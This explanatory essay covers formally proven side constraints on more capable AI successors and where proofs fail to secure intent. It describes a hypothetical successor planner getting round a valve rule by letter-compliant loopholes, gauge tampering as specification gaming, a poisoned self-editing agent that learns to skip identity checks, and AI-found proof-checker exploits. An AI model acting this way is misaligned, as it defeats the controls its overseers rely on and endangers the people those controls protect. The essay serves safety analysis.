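# When a more capable successor obeys the wording of a proven constraint and defeats its purpose

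## Parents, successors and proven constraints

AI systems increasingly help make the systems that replace them. A system may write its replacement's code, pick its training data, or only decide whether to accept a new version that something else has proposed. The parent is the agent or human team that builds or approves the new system, and the successor is the new, more capable agent. The successor has abilities that the parent lacks, and the parent will usually want to rule out some uses of them. The parent can demand a mathematical proof, before the successor runs, that it will never use its abilities in those ways. Researchers have studied this approach since at least the early 2010s.

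Such a proof applies to a formal specification, which is the constraint written in exact logical terms. The parent cares about the constraint's intent, which is to prevent a particular harm. An action can satisfy the specification and still cause that harm, and a successor that searches more widely than its parent is well placed to find such actions.

Parents of this sort already exist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use feedback to make lasting changes to their own models, prompts, memories and tools, and in some cases to the procedure that produces the next change. Humans may still approve the changes. In one experiment in the survey, Roesner and Kohno used a system called Hyperagents, in which a "meta-agent" edits both a working agent and its own method of editing. They poisoned the benchmark with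 tasks involving websites that had certified their own identity, and the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the identity check on secure web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

Proofs are much rarer in this setting than self-revision. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving physical machines, credits Fulton and Platzer with controller updates that preserve the controller's safety proof, but only within a family of updates specified in advance. Nobody can yet obtain a proof on demand for an arbitrary successor, so the general case is still partly a thought experiment, with some narrow working examples.

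### A search with some actions removed

The simplest model of an agent is a search. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write it as "arg max", an operation that takes a score for every available action and returns the action with the highest score. With A for the set of available actions and f(a) for how well action a serves the goal, the agent does this:

choose the a in A that makes f(a) largest

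Demski and Garrabrant argue that this picture fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, because such an agent has no clean function from actions to results. The picture is still good enough for stating what a constraint does.

A side constraint limits what the agent may do while it pursues the goal. It leaves f alone and shortens the list. If C(a) means "action a respects the constraint", the search becomes:

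choose the a in A, among those for which C(a) is true, that makes f(a) largest

A parent could instead subtract a penalty from f for each unwanted act, but a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty. A side constraint rules out the act however large the gain. It doesn't change how the agent ranks the remaining options, so an outcome that scored well before the constraint was added still scores well by any permitted route.

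Engineers have built proven constraints for agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a small program, the shield, between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the shield works out which actions could lead to a breach of a written rule and lets the agent choose only from the rest. In a second arrangement, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces its choice with a safe one when necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only where a breach could follow. Minimal interference is good when the rule is the right one, but it also means that the shield is designed to leave available anything the rule fails to cover.

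### Why a parent would want a proof

A parent cannot check a more capable successor by working out what it would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A parent that could do this would already know everything the successor was going to come up with, so the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making them. A spectator can still be confident that Deep Blue will win, so it is possible to know a general fact about the moves without knowing the moves themselves.

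A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's computation by hand and predict every move. That is true, so the principle depends on limits of time and computing power. Real parents have such limits. A water company, for example, would have no reason to buy a controller if it had to replay each of the controller's decisions by hand.

So the parent has to reason about all the successor's actions together. It wants to know that C(a) holds for every action a the successor might take, without learning which a it will be. Tests cannot establish this, since they cover only the situations someone thought to try. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and suggest that an agent about to approve something smarter than itself may need a comparable standard.

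The parent can be a person or a machine. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use one definition for both cases, under which a "trustor" trusts a "trustee" when the trustor would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. They concede that theorems of this kind are still far from yielding much practical advice.

### The chocolate model

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the online writer cousin_it, gives a toy model of approval by proof. A computer program X faces one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it is given, as its successor. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program that those programs accept says yes, and so on. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) makes this definition exact. X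 is a winner if every program says yes to chocolate in every finite sequence that begins with X and in which each program accepts the next.

Some winners are easy to write. A program can say yes to chocolate and refuse all successors, which is safe and rules out any improvement. It can accept only exact copies of its own source code, in which case renaming one variable disqualifies an otherwise identical successor. Or it can accept Y exactly when Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that Y is a winner. A parent of this last sort never has to run Y or guess what it will do, and Y may be as clever as it likes. (Self-reference raises a separate logical difficulty, the Löbian obstacle: such a program cannot establish that its own method of proof is trustworthy, and so it refuses even a copy of itself.)

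The proof guarantees that Y and every later program in the chain will say yes to chocolate. In the toy example, that is all the author could want, because the example contains only the two questions. Nobody eats the chocolate or swaps it for something else. If Y were in a world where it could do other things, the proof would still guarantee only the answers about chocolate.

### Proof by invariant

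A standard form of proof about an agent that acts over time uses an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The property therefore holds after one step, hence after two, and hence after any number, without anyone having to trace the steps one by one.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a worked case, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second; between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second regardless. After the valve switches, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of moments, G means "at every moment", and the part of the rule about the water reads:

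G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

"The level is below 100" is too weak to serve as an invariant. A tank at 97 litres satisfies it, but opening the valve then commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, and those 6 litres could raise the level to 103. To hold after every step, the invariant must also require that the level will stay below 100 through any inflow to which the valve is already committed. The shield therefore does not open the valve above 93 litres, since 93 + 6 is 99. When the water runs low, it opens the valve until the level is back to 4. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm finds such limits by treating control as a game against the environment, here with 602 states, and keeping the states from which the controller can always avoid a breach.

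All of this depends on a world model, the formal description of the environment that the proof assumes. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres a second, the proof would still be valid, but the tank could overflow.

### The pumping station

The rest of the argument needs an example with a more detailed environment than a tank. Suppose an agent runs a pumping station, and its goal is to keep a town's storage tanks full at the lowest electricity cost. Valve V connects a high-pressure main to the town's pipes, and sensor S measures the pressure in the main. The town's pipes are old and burst easily, so the operators, who are the parent, impose a side constraint: never open valve V while sensor S reads above 5 bar. They intend to keep all high-pressure water out of the town's pipes. A spring shuts V unless an open command arrives every second, so the rule covers holding the valve open as well as opening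 it.

Write s for the number that S reports in a given second, and open(V) for the agent's sending V an open command in that second. The formal specification is:

G( s > 5 → ¬open(V) )

In words: at every moment, if the reading is above 5, the agent does not send V an open command.

The operators now want to install a successor with a far better planner. The planner may propose anything, but each of the agent's commands to V must pass through a gate, a short piece of code that checks s and forwards an open command only if s is 5 or less. The invariant is that the log of past seconds contains no second in which s was above 5 and the agent sent V an open command.

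- At the start the log is empty, so it contains no such second.
- Suppose the log is clean so far. In the next second, either s is above 5 and the gate forwards no open command, or s is 5 or less and the rule permits one. The new entry is clean in both cases, and so is the longer log.

By induction, the log is clean at every length, as the formula requires. The certificate is this argument, written out in full for a machine to check. It holds if the checker, the compiler and the hardware (the trusted base) work correctly.

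The planner does not appear in the proof, so making it a thousand times more capable would not make the proof any longer. Alshiekh and colleagues claim a similar advantage for shields, whose guarantees depend very little on how the learner works inside. For a narrow rule about a single output, a gate makes an artificial general running a whole war nearly as easy to certify as a military drone. This complicates a contrast drawn by Soares and Fallenstein, who say that present methods could verify the drone against certain rules of engagement but call the general a different problem altogether. The general still differs from the drone in how many other ways it has to achieve what a blocked output would have achieved.

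One evening the pressure in the main is 8 bar and the town's tanks are low. Opening V would fill them cheaply, and the gate will not allow it. The successor searches what is left, and finds these:

| Action | Reading s | Does the agent send V an open command? | Formula | Water entering the town's pipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a second valve, W, on a bypass from the same main | 8 | No | Satisfied | 8 bar |
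| Open V while S is offline and reads zero | 0 | Yes | Satisfied | 8 bar |
| Have another controller, such as the fire service's, open V | 8 | No | Satisfied | 8 bar |

Each action gets around a different part of the rule's wording. The formula contains no symbol for W. It refers to the reading rather than the pressure, and the two matched on every day that the operators had in mind. The term open(V) stands for a command from this agent, so a command from another controller does not count. (Whether a constraint also binds the agents that a successor builds is a related, harder problem.) In all three cases the gate works perfectly and the certificate remains correct. The successor doesn't need to want to harm the town. The three actions score well because they fill the tanks, as opening V would have.

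An engineer may reply that the operators wrote a poor rule and should have limited the pressure on the town's side of the valves. That may be right, but much of the dispute is about how much well-written rules can help against a successor that searches more widely than the people who write them.

When the successor finds such actions, the proof can help, make no difference, or do harm. It helps by ruling out the most direct route at every moment, whatever plans the planner generates, so the operators can spend their attention elsewhere. It may make no difference on the evening in question, because W would have been just as available without it. It may do harm if the operators read "proven safe" on the certificate, send the night shift home, and install a planner they would otherwise have turned down.

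## What a proof establishes and what it leaves open

A certificate establishes a conditional statement:

if the trusted base is correct and the world model is accurate, the system satisfies the formal specification

The world model for the pumping station has only two assumptions: every command from the agent to V passes through the gate, and the gate receives the same number that S reports.

If any part of the world model or the trusted base is wrong, the station may still run safely, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of a programming newsletter, points out that engineers sometimes add an assumption only because it makes the proof easier. The code can then keep working after the assumption stops being true.

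The operators also need the formula, when satisfied, to keep high-pressure water out of the town's pipes, which the conditional does not cover. That depends partly on the spring that shuts V. The proof would still hold without the spring, since the formula concerns commands, but if the spring broke, V could stay open with no command at all.

### Wording, model and machine

Even when the proof is valid, a constraint can fail to achieve its purpose in three ways: the specification may not say what its writers wanted, the world model may not match the world, or the machine running the program may not behave as the proof assumes.

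Opening valve W and having the fire service's controller open V are both failures of wording. Even if the world model described W and the other controller perfectly, the formula would still permit both actions.

Much smaller programs have this problem too. "Leftpad" adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width, and programmers have submitted verified versions to a project run by the Computer Things author. Most of these versions misalign some text because the proofs concern the number of characters, and a Hebrew letter with its marks can count as several characters while taking up the space of one. Proving what users wanted would have been far harder, since the core Unicode standard runs to 1,243 pages and alignment on a screen also depends on the font.

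The position is worse for most software, according to *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that verifies systems for clients. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of the PDF format. The result matched neither how real PDF readers behave nor how Galois thought they should behave. A large share of real PDF files are malformed, and every reader repairs them in its own way. Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and operating-system kernel and then get stuck, because few other systems have a specification to verify them against.

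Opening V while S is offline is a failure of the model, though strictly the operators made the false assumption that the reading follows the pressure, and the certificate did not contain it. If they had written the formula about the pressure itself, they would have needed to include "the reading equals the pressure" in the world model before they could prove anything about the gate. The water would still have reached the same pipes, but the fault would have been a false assumption in the certificate instead of a poor proxy in the formula. Computer Things finds the same ambiguity in some well-known faulty proofs of binary search, a method for looking things up in a sorted list. The proofs treated whole numbers as unlimited, but on real computers a large enough sum overflows. One can call that a wrong property or a wrong assumption.

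The gate works correctly during all three of the successor's actions, so none of them depends on the machine departing from what was proved. A compiler fault could cause such a departure. Suppose it makes the gate store the pressure reading in hundredths of a bar in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. A pressure of 8 bar is 800 hundredths, but the byte keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 32. The gate therefore reads the pressure as 0.32 bar and forwards the open command. The agent has then broken the formula itself, so this is not a letter-compliant violation.

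### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for all of these failures in real code. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each is a distributed system, in which several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives a crash. The servers keep their copies consistent by following a protocol, which is hard to implement correctly. The proofs cover the protocols but not the "shim", a layer of code that connects them to the network, the disk and the clients.

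Fonseca and colleagues worked out the developers' assumptions from the code and documentation, then tried to violate them with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs: 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools and 11 in the shim layers. They also spent more than eight months searching specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none.

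One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A network can deliver the same packet twice, and a client that gets no reply will send its request again. A server that keeps a counter may therefore receive two copies of a single "add one" request. IronFleet's server recognised repeats and ignored them, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer ignored repeats, and the altered server still passed verification. They then combined the server's specification with that of IronFleet's counter program and proved by machine that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

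IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They knew that the specification didn't cover repeats, said that the application could deal with them, and added a comment to the source code to clarify this. Their own server handled repeats properly, so users weren't affected. The omission matters more when someone replaces the server, because a new one that has to meet only the specification can drop the check if that makes it faster. A successor can likewise drop anything its parent did that the specification didn't require.

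A bug in Verdi's shim layer let clients inject commands. Clients sent their requests as text, and the server treated a line break as the start of a new request. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by the text of another request. The server read this as two requests and sent back two answers, but the client had made only one request, so it read the first answer and left the second unread. In the test, the client next asked for key 1 and received the leftover value of key 2. It then asked for key 2 and received the value of key 1, and from then on each answer belonged to the previous request. The protocol could work perfectly throughout, because its proof covered the commands that reached it and rested on the assumption that clients had meant to send them.

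The verification tools could fail more completely. A build program in IronFleet stopped reading the verifier's report at the error count and missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so every program passed when the prover crashed, including programs that asserted something false. The developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash and led Fonseca and colleagues to discover the bug.

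Most of the shim bugs are failures of the model. For instance, the developers had assumed that the network never duplicates or drops packets, or that the disk never stops halfway through a write. One bug is better described as a failure between proof and machine. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The crash happened in a function that the proof assistant had generated from verified code. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

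The verified protocols' record is still impressive. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems that have no proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing bug totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are far larger, do much more and have many more users. They attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy. A verified component can break its specification only if the developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides the first.

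Fonseca and colleagues also built PK, a toolkit that tests only what a proof assumes, mainly where verified code meets the rest of the system. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after studying those same bugs, so it would probably do less well on systems they had not studied.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in a pair of cryptographic libraries that came with formal proofs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs themselves, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library converts data into bytes. The statements being proved therefore need as much testing as the code around the proof.

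### A verified compression library under attack

AI systems can now write both the code and the proof. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It* (2026), an essay from the developers of Lean, a programming language in which people also write machine-checked proofs, describes an experiment with the compression library zlib. Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrote zlib in Lean with little human guidance, ran the library's existing tests on the new version, and proved properties of it. The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, is:

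decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level

The AI chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, and the limit has nothing to do with compression. Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version of the theorem with an adjustable limit instead.

The essay makes a strong case for proofs over tests. A sufficiently adversarial system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests with bad code. The essay's example is an AI-written compiler that hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. A proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. Trying to prove something also exposes hidden assumptions, because a proof that relies on one can't be completed until someone states it.

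This is right about inputs, but the statement is easier to game. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same. lean-zip does compress data, and its developers proved other properties, but this theorem alone doesn't show that it makes any file smaller.

In April 2026 a programmer fuzzed lean-zip and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. It found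 no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n bytes plus 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit machine can count only up to 2^64 − 1, after which it starts again from zero. A ZIP file of 156 bytes can claim to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes of compressed data, and then the sum is:

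24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the machine stores as 23

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that date. Proofs in Lean assume that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out this fault.

The other bug was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code took the claimed size from the file without checking it against the file's actual size, then tried to allocate more memory than the computer had.

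The programmer compares the outcome with earlier tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a generator of random C programs, to find more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert's unverified front end, and they found none in its verified optimisation stages.

The lean-zip result is encouraging, but it answers a narrower question than the post's title suggests. The tools looked for crashes and memory faults, and the Lean language prevents most memory faults in any program, whether or not anything has been proved about it. The agent itself credited Lean's type system for the result. The evidence that decompression always returns the original data is still mainly the proof.

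### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The runtime overflow affects programs after Lean has checked them. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described a fault that affected the checking itself. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short sham proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, with the blue ticks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished proof.

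The fault was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has both a logical definition of this function, used in proofs, and compiled code that runs fast. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition correctly gives the empty text, because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits started from the text "a truly marvelous proof", proved by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and then proved by running the compiled code that the same piece was the full phrase. Together these proofs make an empty text equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

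Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof, had made no mistake. The sham relied on a shortcut called native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code to do a calculation and adds the result to the proof as an extra axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have shown the extra one beside the three standard ones. In December 2025, in a discussion of an earlier mismatch that cmlsharp (2025) had reported, another user, Eric Wieser, remarked that native evaluation was well known to have such bugs.

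The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report. In the meantime, a parent that relied on the blue ticks could have accepted a false theorem about a successor. Reading the list of axioms would have given it a reason to refuse the theorem.

### Errors that somebody is looking for

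The kernel has had faults too. In October 2025 Computer Things mentioned bugs in the prover only for completeness, because it considered them much rarer than other failures of verified code. That was a fair judgement about proofs by people trying to get them right, but it soon became outdated. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a kernel fault with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a sham disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and published it three days after the fix came out.

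Kumar's sham passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' explanation at length. The sham contained an expression that exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check the expression at all, while nanoda checked it but missed a wrong name inside it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected more such exploits, writing that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" in a comment quoted in Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). By mid-September, adversarial testing with AI had found three more kernel faults, which the developers fixed in Lean 4.34.0 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

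The Collatz case weakens the redundancy argument. People's accidental mistakes seldom match, so the verifier catches most errors in the code. But a search that gets credit for any accepted proof can keep trying combinations until it finds two mistakes that match.

Lean's developers already allow for this. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends that someone write out the theorem separately in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the proposed proof in isolation, runs it through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the theorem as written. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the July fault could get past comparator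 too, although a sham proof would also have needed a bug in any second checker. Even if every checker works, someone still has to make sure that the theorem means what the parent thinks it means.

Proven code has held up well under hard testing, and its failures have been concentrated in the statements, assumptions and software around it. In each case, though, the search for failures came from outside the verified system. IronFleet's server gained nothing by counting a request twice, and lean-zip did not search for the archives that crashed it. The successor at the pumping station differs because its own planner does the searching.

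## Obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

Any action a that an agent could take raises two separate questions. One is whether a satisfies the formal specification, which is C(a). The other is whether a respects the intent behind the specification, which can be written I(a). A letter-compliant violation is an action for which:

C(a) is true and I(a) is false

The gap is the set of actions in A, the list of actions open to the agent, that satisfy C but not I. It is empty only if C(a) implies I(a) for every a in A. A certificate covers only C(a), because nobody wrote I in a form that a proof could use. If the operators of the pumping station had been able to write I that way, they would have used it as the specification.

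At the station, the two questions sort actions like this:

| | Intent respected | Intent defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Formula satisfied | Open V at 3 bar, with S reading 3 | Open the bypass valve W at 8 bar |
| Formula broken | Open V at 3 bar, with a faulty S reading 9 | Open V at 8 bar, with S reading 8 |

I(a) covers only the purpose of this constraint. The operators wrote the rule about V to protect the town's pipes. If the successor floods a farmer's field while filling the tanks but doesn't damage the pipes, the operators will be unhappy, but the rule will have served its purpose.

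A plain breach makes C(a) false, as the compiler fault in the gate did. A faulty proof is a defect in the certificate, not an action. A parent who accepts one has no assurance even that C(a) is true, just as a reader who trusted the sham proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had no assurance that the theorem was true.

Accidents are harder to separate, because an accident can also satisfy the formula and defeat its purpose. Suppose the station's old controller opens V at six every morning if S reads 5 or less. One night lightning takes S offline, the reading drops to zero while the main is at 8 bar, and at six the controller opens V. The formula holds and the pipes burst, so the action fits the definition. The difference is that the old controller does this only by chance. If S fails on two nights a year, and the main is at high pressure on one night in ten, it will happen about once in five years,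 and the operators can work that out from the maintenance log. A planner that gains by opening V while S is offline will use every such night, and might schedule repairs to S for evenings when the tanks are low, so the operators can learn very little about the risk from the log.

Specification gaming usually concerns the goal. If the successor's score depends on the reported level in the tanks, it could tamper with the gauges so that they always report full, and score well without moving any water or touching valve V. An agent gets no reward for satisfying a side constraint. It exploits the gap between the constraint's wording and its purpose because doing so serves its goal. Progress toward that goal may be measured accurately, since the tanks do fill when the successor opens W. Better gauges would stop the tampering but would not reduce the successor's incentive to open W.

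### The 2017 attack on Wi-Fi

A real protocol with real proofs gives the definition a harder test. WPA2, the security protocol behind most Wi-Fi connections when the attack appeared, has two main parts. A handshake gives a client (a laptop, say) and an access point (a home router) a fresh session key, and an encryption layer uses the key to hide their traffic. The handshake takes four messages:

1. The access point sends the client a random number.
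2. The client picks a random number of its own, then computes the session key from both numbers and a secret that the two sides already share, such as the Wi-Fi password. It sends back its number with a code that only a holder of the key could produce.
3. The access point computes the same key, checks the code, and replies with a code of its own.
4. The client installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it, and sets a packet counter to zero. It then sends a final confirmation, and the access point installs the key as well.

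In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved the protocol correct one section at a time. Their results included proofs that the session key stays private and that each side can be sure of the other's identity, the two properties people most want from a handshake.

The encryption layer has proofs too. For each packet, the client feeds the key and a counter value into a cipher, which produces a string of random-looking bits called the keystream, z. The client combines the message m with z to get the ciphertext c = m ⊕ z, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The counter goes up with every packet, so every packet gets a new z. Green (2017) notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* that the proofs for this kind of encryption all require that no counter value repeat under the same key.

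In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven, found a way to make it repeat. The attacker sits between the client and the access point and blocks the fourth message. The access point hears nothing, so it sends the third message again. The client, which has already begun encrypting, follows the standard: it installs the same key a second time and sets the counter back to zero. Its next packets reuse the keystreams of its earlier ones. For two packets with the same z:

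c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ z) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ z) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a routine request that many devices send, they can immediately recover m₂.

The attacker needs no password and never learns the session key, and the client and the access point are the devices they appear to be. Both of the handshake's proven properties therefore hold while a stranger reads the traffic. The encryption proofs also still hold, because they are conditional and their condition is false here. If C stands for the two handshake properties and a for the client's second installation of the key, then C(a) is true. I(a) is false, because the purpose of encrypting a network is to keep strangers from reading its traffic.

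The result was worse on some devices, such as those running Android 6, where the repeated message made the client install an all-zero key, which any attacker can guess. The key in use was then no longer private, so this was a plain breach caused by faulty code. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (Singh, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) applies the same distinction to a range of Wi-Fi attacks. It uses the automated prover Tamarin to determine whether each attack violates a property that the standard requires, or whether the required properties are insufficient.

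The Wi-Fi case isn't a perfect match for the pumping station. It is partly a failure of the model, because the encryption proofs relied on a property of the counter that the handshake did not ensure. The client also had nothing to gain from reinstalling its key, and outsiders did all the searching, as they did with lean-zip.

### What the later model added

Green suggests that the problem went unnoticed because people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, and apparently nobody had looked closely at the two joined together. Green blames the difficulty of the job, since the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of pieces. A reader replied that putting the proofs together would have been easy, and that the standards body could have required it.

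In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built the first model detailed enough to show the attack. In their slides for the paper, they put the effort at about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard, which is more than three thousand pages long.

Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 proof by He and colleagues, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof left out the properties of the encryption layer. It included only the counter for the group key (a second key, for broadcasts to all clients) and assumed that this counter only goes up, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. It also assumed that each exchange runs straight from the first message to the last, so a client in the model could never go back and receive the third message again.

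The new model includes these things. It has seven interacting state machines, which are diagrams of the conditions a device can be in and the moves between them. It covers repeated messages, key renewals, a queue in which messages wait for encryption, and a power-saving mode in which clients sleep. In 2018, after the first round of repairs, Vanhoef and Piessens used this mode in new versions of the attack, even though the mode looks irrelevant to security.

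The main property was still a familiar one. Leaving aside attackers who have stolen the shared secret, it reads:

if a client installs a key, there is no time at which the attacker knows that key

This formula alone leaves the same gap as before, since the attacker could read traffic without knowing the key. Cremers and colleagues closed the gap by adding a rule to the world model that gives the attacker the key whenever they obtain two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value. Real attackers usually get less than that, but under this pessimistic rule any repeated counter value shows up as a lost key. The 2017 attack therefore violates the formula, and the prover can find it.

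They proved that, with two repairs, the keys stay private and the handshake confirms identities. The repairs require a client never to reset the counter of a key it is already using, and to delete the group key before it goes to sleep. The proof needed about 70 lemmas.

They also acknowledge a remaining gap. If an attacker could make a client reinstall an old group key, the attacker could replay old broadcasts to that client without violating any of the properties they proved. They had neither found such an attack on the repaired protocol nor shown that none exists.

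### Gregory v. Helvering

In one tax case, the party bound by the rule searched for a way around it. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. The shares had risen in value, and Gregory wanted the profit. If United had sold them and paid her the proceeds, United would have owed tax on the gain, and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend.

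Congress had made an exception for companies that reorganise. A shareholder who received stock under "a plan of reorganization" owed no tax on receiving it. The Revenue Act of 1928 defined a reorganisation to include a transfer by one company of all or part of its assets to another, provided that the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets out what Gregory did:

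- On 18 September 1928 she had a new company, the Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware.
- On 21 September United transferred the 1,000 Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
- On 24 September Averill dissolved and handed its only assets, the Monitor shares, to Gregory. She sold them at once for $133,333.33.

United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill immediately afterwards, so the transfer met every element of the definition. Gregory treated her Averill shares as untaxed and reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88 on the sale, after deducting a cost of $57,325.45. Averill had existed for six days and had done no other business.

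The tax commissioner ignored the arrangement and taxed the money as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, reasoning that the steps had really happened and that Congress had drafted the statute so precisely that it left little room to infer anything more. An appeal court reversed the Board in March 1934. Hand (1934), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, wrote for the court that facts could fit the dictionary definition of every term in the statute and still not be what Congress meant. He reasoned that a sentence may mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". The Supreme Court agreed on 7 January 1935, holding that the scheme was "conducted according to the terms of subdivision (B)" but lay outside "the plain intent of the statute".

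Hand corrected the commissioner by pointing out that Averill was a real company and that the shares had in fact changed hands. False paperwork would have been a plain breach. Both courts accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows. They ruled against Gregory because no business was being reorganised, not because she wanted to avoid tax. The test depended on what the transaction was, so someone who had made the same arrangement innocently would also have lost. I(a) likewise depends on the action and not on the agent's motive.

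The U.S. Supreme Court read "transfer" to mean a transfer that forms part of reorganising a business, and Gregory's did not. On that reading, she broke the rule and C(a) was false all along. Judges have the last word on what a statute's terms mean, and they can decide after seeing what somebody has done. A proof checker cannot reinterpret a term in this way. The operators fixed the meaning of open(V) before the successor ran, so the formula is true for valve W whatever anyone thinks of the result. The Board's remark that fine drafting leaves little room for inference fits a formal specification, which leaves none, much better than it fitted the Revenue Act.

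The courts also had time, because Gregory could still pay the extra tax when they decided the case more than six years after the sale. A ruling that late would not undo the damage from burst pipes.

### When the authors had never decided

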